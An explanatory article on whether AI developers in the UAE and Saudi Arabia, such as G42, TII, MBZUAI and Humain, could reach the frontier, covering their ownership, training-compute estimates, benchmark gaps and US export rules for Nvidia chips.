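# Could Gulf AI companies become frontier developers on imported chips?

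## Who are the Gulf's AI developers, and what would make one a frontier developer?

Several organisations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia train their own AI language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A government, ruling family or sovereign wealth fund owns, funds or chairs each of them. Some belong to groups that also build data centres, with plans among the largest in the world. Most of the chips for those data centres come from the American company Nvidia, and the US government decides how many can be exported to the Gulf.

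The biggest project is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of its first phase, a 1 gigawatt (GW) data centre within a planned 5 GW campus. It is the largest such deployment outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and the Emirati company G42 leads the consortium behind it. A year later the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts (MW), or 4% of the planned campus, would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official*, 2026). If the campus ever runs at full capacity, it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*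 (2026).

G42 builds and leases out data centers, but it also trains language models, as do a state research institute and a university in the same city. Chips for a gigawatt cluster are going there. Could one of these teams use them to match the best models in the world?

### The organisations and their owners

G42 is a holding company founded in 2018. Its companies include Inception, which develops AI models, Core42, which sells cloud computing, and Khazna, which runs data centres. Inception's best-known model is Jais, a language model for Arabic and English that G42 released in August 2023 with a local university and the American chip company Cerebras Systems.

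Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42. He is a brother of the UAE's president, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and, as Fortune (2024) noted, the country's national security adviser. The exact size of the state's share in G42 is unclear. The Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala did not disclose its stake when it bought into the company, though it handed over Khazna in the deal, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Microsoft is also a minority shareholder. Its president, Brad Smith, attends board meetings alongside Egon Durban of the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*.

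American ownership of G42 may grow. EnterpriseAM reports that under a US export rule of July 2026, G42 and Core42 will lose their special access to chips in April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department renews its approval. Export-control experts told the outlet that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. If an American buyer acquired a majority of G42, the company would no longer be a local developer (one based in the host country and owned or backed there), even if it stayed in the UAE.

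G42 owns a majority of Khazna, and Silver Lake and MGX have held minority stakes since March 2025, according to Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025). MGX is an investment firm that the Abu Dhabi government set up in 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and a target of $100 billion in assets. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX. The firm doesn't train models itself, but it pays for data centres and owns part of the companies that make the best models, which gives the UAE another way of getting close to those models. EnterpriseAM lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among MGX's investments.

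The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The council is a government body, so TII has no shareholders. The Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs the council (Advanced Technology Research Council, *Executive Board*).

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi worked with G42 on Jais. Its Institute of Foundation Models now trains its own family of models, called K2, which is unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2.

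Saudi Arabia has concentrated its effort in one company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman founded in May 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*). The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51%. The state oil company Aramco bought the other 49% for about $2.6 billion, in a deal that the two shareholders announced as complete on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Humain's remit runs from data centres to applications and includes an Arabic language model, ALLaM. Its chief executive is Tareq Amin, a former Aramco executive.

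| Organisation | Owner or parent | Chair or founder | Role | Best-known model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Mubadala, Microsoft and Silver Lake among the shareholders | Sheikh Tahnoon (chair) | Holding company | Jais, through Inception |
| Inception | G42 | – | Develops models | Jais |
| Core42 | G42 | – | Cloud computing | – |
| Khazna | G42 (majority), MGX, Silver Lake | – | Data centres | – |
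| MGX | Abu Dhabi government | Sheikh Tahnoon (chair) | Investment | – |
| TII | Advanced Technology Research Council | Sheikh Khaled (chairs the council) | Applied research | Falcon |
| MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi's state university for AI | – | Teaching and research | K2 |
| Humain | Public Investment Fund 51%, Aramco 49% | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman (founder) | Data centres, cloud, models, applications | ALLaM |

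Abu Dhabi's three model developers are formally separate, but a small group of people oversees them. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, whose tasks include regulation. Sheikh Khaled is vice-chairman, and the members include G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Faisal Al Bannai, secretary-general of TII's parent, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi*. Al Mubarak, who is on G42's board, also sits on the ATRC's board, according to the ATRC's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed issues resolution*. A handful of people could therefore presumably decide to give TII's researchers G42's chips and make a single national attempt at a frontier model. They have not done so, and the Falcon, Jais and K2 model families remain separate.

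### What counts as a frontier developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best existing models. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself, rather than hosting, adapting or reselling them. To qualify, a developer needs a model that performs at that level, the computing power to train it, and staff of its own who can train another.

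The capability test applies to general-purpose models, so leading in one narrow area is not enough to meet it. In October 2026 TII released Falcon-Emirati, a language model for the Emirati dialect. It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a benchmark of everyday expressions, heritage and poetry, and beat every open-source model in the evaluation, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. The model is useful to people who speak the dialect, but a model can lead in Emirati poetry and trail badly in mathematics or programming. Beating open-source models also doesn't show how a model compares with closed ones, which include most of the strongest.

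The level also keeps rising. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020, but a new model of that quality would not be considered one today. A developer that takes three years to match this year's best model will by then be three years behind. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, so they tend to use an amount of training compute instead. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations. But as computing gets cheaper, models can cross that threshold without being anywhere near the best.

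Companies and officials use "frontier" more loosely. G42's board has committed itself to closer collaboration between the UAE and the US in "frontier technology", which could include a cloud contract. EnterpriseAM writes of the Gulf's ambition to be a major actor "on the frontier" of AI, which a country could achieve by hosting other companies' data centers. These uses are not exactly wrong, but they don't show whether a developer can train a frontier model.

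### How to measure training compute

Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. A simple rule gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it is trained on. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

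GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the figure OpenAI published. GPT-1 had taken about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP two years earlier, so the compute used to train OpenAI's best model had grown more than three thousandfold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. The rule also covers only the main phase of training, on a large body of text. Developers now follow this with long phases in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems, and these phases take additional compute.

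Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that went on sale in 2022) that would have the same computing speed. A chip that runs two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, but 40% of that is a good result in a large run, because chips spend time waiting for one another. At 40%, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

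Data-centre announcements, however, mostly give capacity in watts. The useful figure is IT power, the electricity the computers draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. An H100 with its share of the server and network draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1 GW of IT power could run about 700,000 of them, or a smaller number of newer chips with more total computing power. If the 1 GW is the supply to the whole site and overheads add 30% to what the computers draw, only about 770 MW reaches the computers. Announcements often leave unclear whether the figure is for IT power or the whole site.

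### The ability to do it again

Compute alone would not show whether a company is a frontier developer, because a company can obtain a strong model without being able to make one. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and some of these models are very good. A team can train one further on, say, Arabic text (continued pre-training), or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Either method may produce a model that performs nearly as well as the original at a small part of the cost. But the team then has to wait for someone else to produce the next original, and it has learned little about how to do so itself.

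TII has some evidence to offer on this test, but only at small scale. It built Falcon-Emirati on its own earlier model, Falcon-H1-Arabic. Jais is a less clear case because Cerebras shared in the work. But Falcon-Emirati has only 7 billion parameters, and repeating a run of that size doesn't show that a team could manage one with thousands of times the compute, where chips fail every day and a mistake in the training recipe can waste months. TII may not even be aiming for that scale. WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher at TII, cites Falcon as evidence that advanced AI does not require vast computing resources. That approach makes sense for an institute that wants useful Arabic models, but it gives the staff little practice at the scale where frontier developers work.

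### Owning, operating and using a cluster

The owner, operator and user of a large cluster are often different companies. The owner pays for the building or the chips, which may have separate owners. The operator keeps the machines running and rents them out, and the user decides what to run on them, so only the user trains a model. A frontier developer doesn't need to own a data centre. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided. A company that owns several data centres may also have no chips free for a training run.

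G42 covers all three roles. Khazna provides the buildings, Core42 operates chips inside them, and Inception could use those chips, as could any other customer. The largest customer is Microsoft, according to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*. They reported that the agreement of May 2025 would let 500,000 of Nvidia's top chips into the UAE each year, with 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies. Far fewer have arrived. Under the agreement, Emirati researchers would get at most G42's share of 100,000 chips a year, and Patel and colleagues expected American hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, to use those chips as well.

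Humain is in a similar position. It has agreed to build a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Kahn judges that Humain's biggest impact may come from leasing capacity to others. In October 2026, Humain and its partner DataVolt announced a preliminary agreement with the cloud company Nebius, which would take up to half of the first 100 MW at a planned campus in the new city of Neom, Arab News reports. Capacity that goes to these customers increases the computing power in Saudi Arabia but not the amount available to ALLaM's developers.

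A Gulf developer could also, in principle, train a model without importing chips, by using Core42's computing capacity in the United States. Core42 has capacity in Texas and at a campus in upstate New York that the American company TeraWulf built for it. The New York campus had 70 MW in 2025.

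## How far behind the frontier are the models they have trained?

A Gulf developer probably came closest to the frontier in September 2023, when TII released Falcon 180B, the strongest model that anyone could download at the time. TII's own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), ranked it among the three best in the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. That ranking was flattering, since Falcon 180B scored about 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86%. Falcon's score was level with that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Still, TII was only three years old and had trained the model from scratch.

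MBZUAI now develops the Gulf's largest models. Its latest, K2 Horizon, came out in September 2026 and was more than nine months behind the leading American models, even on a generous reading of its test scores. The gap in training compute is about a hundredfold, much wider than in 2023.

### Training compute

The rule of six operations per parameter per token needs only two numbers. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens:

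6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

TII used up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025, 130 times as much computation as TII used.

The table shows the same calculation for other models that Abu Dhabi's developers trained from scratch. The figures for K2-V2 and K2 Horizon are based on MBZUAI's technical reports, *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The last three rows are Epoch's estimates.

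| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used this many times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | G42, MBZUAI, Cerebras | 2023 | 13 billion | 0.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 |
| Falcon 180B | TII | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 130 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | TII | 2025 | 34 billion | about 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 140 |
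| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | 2025 | 70 billion | about 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 100 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 110 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 24 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 210 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | – | – | 9.7 × 10^24 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | 6.6 × 10^25 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | – | – | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1 |

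The compute used in TII's largest training runs has not grown since 2023. After Falcon 180B, TII turned to smaller models. The first, described in its *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), used about a tenth as much compute. Falcon-H1 returned to the 2023 level, with a fifth of Falcon 180B's parameters and five times as much training text.

K2 Horizon is a family of six models. The flagship, which is the largest, has 375 billion parameters but uses fewer than 24 billion at a time. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which a small routing network picks a few parts of the model to process each token. The 32B model took nearly twice as much compute to train as the flagship because it is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter on every token. Training all six took about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If MBZUAI had put that compute into one model, it would have come close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong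 Chinese open-weight model. Six models of different sizes are arguably more useful to other researchers, but a developer trying to reach the frontier would probably have trained just one.

The largest version of Jais 2 has 70 billion parameters. Training a dense model of that size takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. Even if Jais 2 had been pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens of text, as K2 Horizon was, which is unlikely for a model centred on Arabic, its training compute would be under 2% of Grok 4's. In Saudi Arabia, the first large versions of ALLaM started from the weights of Meta's Llama 2, so they do not belong in this comparison.

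Some of these estimates are uncertain. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", and they differ by a factor of almost eight although the two models came out a month apart. The closed models that lead in 2026 have no public estimates. Epoch leaves the compute column blank for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, for instance. The hundredfold gap is therefore measured against one very large model from 2025.

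The totals for K2 Horizon are also slightly too low. They leave out data preparation and reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, though the latter lasted only 4.7 days for the flagship. MBZUAI trained K2 Horizon's weights from scratch, but about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens were synthetic, meaning that other models had written or rewritten the text. Such text can pass on some of the abilities of the model that produced it.

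### Independent test scores

The compute totals alone don't show how good the Gulf's models are, because a small training run can produce a good model. Grok 4 scores 147.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that came out five months later, scores 146.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and slightly less than K2 Horizon 32B's.

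The best independent evidence on K2 Horizon comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests. Its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the flagship 31 points on the company's Intelligence Index, well above the median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size. OpenAI released its own flagship on the same day as K2 Horizon, and the best-scoring version has 57 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

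The 26-point difference is only approximate, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests and does not give the index version beside either score. In a September announcement reproduced by The Code, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Using that score, the gap would be 22 points. K2 Horizon's score has apparently fallen from the 37.8 listed on *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a page on the results-collecting site LLMBase, most likely because the tests got harder.

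Several of the changes happen to be bad for K2 Horizon. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science exam that the best models had mastered and gave more weight to private test questions, which developers can't train for. Version 4.3 then removed τ³-Banking, a simulated customer-service job at a bank and one of the tests where MBZUAI reports beating two versions of GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, including variants of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and CritPt, which poses research problems in physics. MBZUAI's researchers name these two tests as the flagship's main weakness.

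On other tests the flagship does better, at least by MBZUAI's own measurements. *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the model's Hugging Face page, calls it "competitive with closed frontier models" on agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps without help. Its score of 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, partly supports this, since it is ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra and close to GPT-5.6 Luna. But the version of GPT-5.6 among the leaders on the Intelligence Index is Sol, and even Sol scored six points below GPT-6 Astra in version 4.3 of the index.

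How many months does this come to? The Intelligence Index can't answer without an older leading model that scored 31 on the same tests. Epoch's index allows a rough estimate, by way of another model:

- In MBZUAI's comparison with four open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, K2 Horizon's flagship came first or second on most agentic and coding tests. Suppose, generously, that it is as capable overall as GLM-5.2.
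- Epoch gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, with 153.4.
- K2 Horizon came out on 3 September 2026, nine and a half months after Gemini 3 Pro.

The real gap is probably longer. MBZUAI picked the tests for its comparison, and they give the most weight to the skills it had trained the model for. Epoch's confidence range for GLM-5.2 is wide, from 149.0 to 159.7, and American developers took from August 2025 to April 2026 to get from the bottom of that range to the top. A year may be a fair guess, but the data don't allow much precision.

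The frontier has moved on since September as well. By November, Artificial Analysis (2026) was ranking a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only second.

It is harder to judge how far behind the other Gulf models are. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2 (High)* gives K2-V2 10 points, against a median of 8 for comparable models. However, the company has not published a score for it under version 5.0.1 and now recommends K2 Horizon instead. Most of the public evidence on Jais 2 and the largest Falcon-H1 comes from their developers.

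### Leading in Arabic, or among small models

Jais 2, the Arabic model from G42's partners, produced noticeably better translations than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on two tests. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the largest version scored 24.9 on ATHAR, which tests translation between classical Arabic and English, while Llama scored 13.7 in the same direction. On ArzEn-ST, which uses Egyptian speech that mixes Arabic and English, the scores were 35.7 and 26.8.

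Llama 3.3 already trailed the best closed models when Meta released it in December 2024. Beating it at translation mostly shows that the developers had more and better Arabic data.

The first Jais was one of the best open models for Arabic at the time, but it was far behind the frontier in general ability. In the English tests in *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter chat version answered 36.1% of MMLU questions correctly. Guessing would have given 25%, and GPT-4 had scored 86% five months earlier, though under somewhat different test conditions.

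MBZUAI claims the best results in the world for K2 Horizon's three smallest models, which have 0.9, 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). MBZUAI makes no such claim for the flagship, which it says is meant to compete with leading open-weight models.

A small model can be the best of its size and still be far behind the best model overall. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.2 on Epoch's index in March 2026, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, scored 146.5, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025. Even with the same methods and data, OpenAI loses roughly nine months of progress by making a model small and cheap. That loss is worth accepting on a phone or a watch, where the large model wouldn't run, but someone who needs a hard physics problem solved would still use the large one.

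### What the teams have done well

Falcon-H1 has an unusual design that suits a developer short of computing power. Most language models rely on attention, a mechanism that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention is accurate, but the computation it needs rises steeply as the text gets longer. A state-space layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes much less computation but loses detail. Every block of Falcon-H1 runs both side by side and combines the results, so the model can handle long documents with less computation.

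*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), a study of the design by outside researchers, compares the smallest Falcon-H1 with a Chinese model that places its less and more compute-intensive layers one after another. The researchers also switched off the components in each of Falcon's 36 blocks in turn. They could do this work on a single chip because TII had published the weights and the model has only about 500 million parameters. They caution that their findings may not hold for larger models.

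MBZUAI's main contribution to efficiency is K2 Horizon 36B, which uses fewer than 5 billion of its parameters for each token. It also uses mixture-of-experts inside the attention mechanism. For each token, a router selects 4 of 64 small networks to compute the information that later tokens can retrieve. MBZUAI trained this model and the dense 32B on the same text, so the comparison between them is unusually well controlled. At the end of pre-training, the 36B trailed the 32B by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests, after using about a seventh of the compute. A similar saving at a hundred times the scale would matter a great deal to a developer with a limited supply of chips, but nobody has yet shown that the saving holds at that scale.

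MBZUAI also publishes far more about its models than most developers. For K2 Horizon it has released 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon*, a day after the launch, that the promised data were missing, but the November technical report lists them as available. The same report gives a speed-up of up to 2.2 times for one much-advertised technique, compared with the roughly three times promised in the launch announcement.

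The logs include the failures, which are some of the best evidence of what the team can do. Large training runs suffer from sudden spikes in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Near the end of the flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. An automatic monitor restarted the run from the latest checkpoint, but it failed again at nearly the same place. Five of the six attempts that reached that point ended in another spike. Going back 3,500 steps got the run past it, but more spikes followed a little further on. The monitor then restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before another, deeper rollback solved the problem.

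Altogether the flagship needed 40 rollbacks in 450,000 steps, compared with 13 in 1.1 million steps for the 32B model. Every developer of large models deals with such failures, though few describe them in this detail. MBZUAI's engineers have now dealt with them in two successive generations, K2-V2 in December 2025 and K2 Horizon nine months later. They therefore meet the test of being able to train another model, at a scale of a few times 10^24 FLOP.

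### Has the gap grown since 2023?

The gap in training compute has clearly widened. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, between five and six times what Falcon 180B took. K2-V2, the Gulf's largest training run since Falcon 180B, used only about a third more compute. GPT-5 took about 13 times as much as K2-V2, if Epoch's estimate is right, and Grok 4 about 100 times as much.

Measured in time, the gap has changed less. Falcon 180B roughly matched GPT-3.5 just over nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, and K2 Horizon was nine and a half months behind on the generous estimate, or perhaps a year. Better methods explain much of how a developer could keep pace with almost no growth in its training runs. Chinese developers have published many of their methods. K2 Horizon's flagship borrows from DeepSeek's design, and its developers used DeepSeek-V3 as the starting point for choosing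 its batch size. The synthetic training text presumably helped too.

A lag of nine months to a year is harder to close than it used to be, though. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, so a team that set out in mid-2023 to match the best model had a fixed target. No model since has led for much more than three months, and the top score rose by 11 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

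The Gulf has also lost its lead in open-weight models. Its Falcon 180B led in 2023, but in September 2026 the leaders on the Intelligence Index were two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

MBZUAI seems to be improving quickly. K2-V2 scored just above the median for its class, while K2 Horizon scored far above the median for its own, although the classes differ and the scores may come from different versions of the index. The K2 Horizon flagship took about half the compute of K2-V2, so a bigger training run can't explain the improvement.

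## Which chips may they import, and on what conditions?

Since July 2026, G42 and its cloud company Core42 have been able to import Nvidia's best chips without a US licence, and no public rule caps the number. The exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless the US Commerce Department renews it. TII and MBZUAI may also be exempt, depending on whether American officials regard them as government agencies. Humain can buy its chips only under licence.

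### How American law reaches a chip in Abu Dhabi

The United States controls sales of advanced chips through its Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. They apply when a chip leaves the United States, when it moves between two foreign countries, and when its user or purpose changes within one country (an in-country transfer). If G42 sold a used server to another company in Abu Dhabi, the sale could therefore need BIS's permission.

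Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on the chip, the country and the user. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains America's closest partners in export control, D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. Part 744 of the regulations also restricts particular users and uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, in any country.

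### From the first controls to the first licences

The licence requirement for the Gulf took effect on 17 November 2023 under the rule in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule aimed to slow China's military modernisation, but it also covered countries through which chips might reach China. It applied to the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both were in group D:4. The concern about diversion had some basis, as a source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

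Under American pressure, G42 began to remove its Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments. These included equipment from Huawei and a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies said that security assurances backed the deal. The investment gave G42 an American shareholder with a reason to watch where its chips went, but G42 still needed licences to import them.

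In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world's countries into three tiers. Close allies could import unlimited chips, a middle tier that included the Gulf states could import limited numbers, and countries such as China and Russia could import none. The Trump administration disliked the rule, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told his staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The older licence requirement for the Gulf stayed in force.

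That same week Donald Trump was in Abu Dhabi to conclude the US-UAE framework. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, only a few paragraphs long, promises the Abu Dhabi campus and a working group to monitor progress, but it gives no figure for chip imports. The figure of 500,000 a year came from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the UAE "could be" allowed that many from 2025. In return, according to the White House, the UAE must invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE.

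The first large approvals for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain came six months later, on 19 November 2025, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If one GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, each could buy up to about 88,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a very large cluster for a Gulf developer, but 35,000 chips are only 7% of the UAE's reported annual quota.

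The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department was still discussing with the companies and did not publish. In February 2026, G42 announced a voluntary plan to develop a system for tracking its American chips cryptographically and checking who used them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*).

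### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further and moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5 through a new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the country's support for American operations, including Operation Epic Fury against Iran, and its commitment to prevent the misuse of sensitive technology. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American data centres.

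The new status makes many other goods easier to export, but BIS still requires a licence for AI chips unless the final recipient and every end user are on its list of approved entities. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check this condition in each transaction. The table shows the position of the main buyers, including those in Saudi Arabia.

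| Buyer | Does it need a licence for advanced chips? | When does the exemption end? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No date |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, for use in the UAE | No | No date |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
| Other UAE state-owned companies, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |
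| Humain and other buyers in Saudi Arabia | Yes | – |

The rule does not cap how many chips anyone on the list may import. BIS describes it as consistent with the May 2025 framework, so the two governments may still have a private understanding about quantities. But the regulation would not stop G42 from importing more than its reported share.

The American companies' approval extends to all their subsidiaries, an advantage over G42 that matters for model development. On the Emirati side, the list names only G42, "including G42 Cloud Technology LLC", and Core42. It omits Khazna and G42's model developer, Inception. BIS may well treat Inception as part of G42, but a cautious supplier would want that in writing before shipping servers to Inception directly. Anthropic is also missing from the list, although MGX is one of its investors.

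The favourable treatment of MGX caused the most political trouble. The firm had paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar) from a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision to favour MGX and called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The favour is limited, because the promise appears only in the preamble, where BIS explains the rule. MGX still has to apply for a licence each time, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out.

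Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate". The company says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### Are TII and MBZUAI government agencies?

If BIS regards TII and MBZUAI as government agencies, they can import as many chips as they can pay for, with no expiry date. But the exemption does not cover grantees of government agencies, which could describe any institute that depends on public research money. It is also unclear whether agencies "of the UAE", as the rule puts it, include those of the emirate of Abu Dhabi or only federal ones. TII has the stronger case because its parent council is part of the government, while MBZUAI is a university and so harder to describe as an agency.

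Either of them could ask BIS for a decision. The commerce secretary has 30 days to answer, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS looks at the applicant's record and its ability to comply with the rules. MBZUAI could also apply for an ordinary licence.

Gulf AI companies could rent computing capacity instead of importing chips. BIS has long advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. On that view, a researcher at TII or Inception who logs in to one of Core42's machines has not imported anything.

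This advice might not hold for a frontier training run, though. In November 2026 BIS published another rule, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau argues in the preamble that an export can be "for" a company that never handles the hardware, if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS applied the argument only to companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries. But if it read "end user" in the Emirati rule the same way, an institute that used most of a cluster for months would count as an end user and would need approval. A small project on a few hundred chips would not raise the issue.

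### Does G42 have to become American?

BIS writes in the preamble to the July rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for authorisation if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. The binding text provides only that their approval will expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and doesn't mention nationality.

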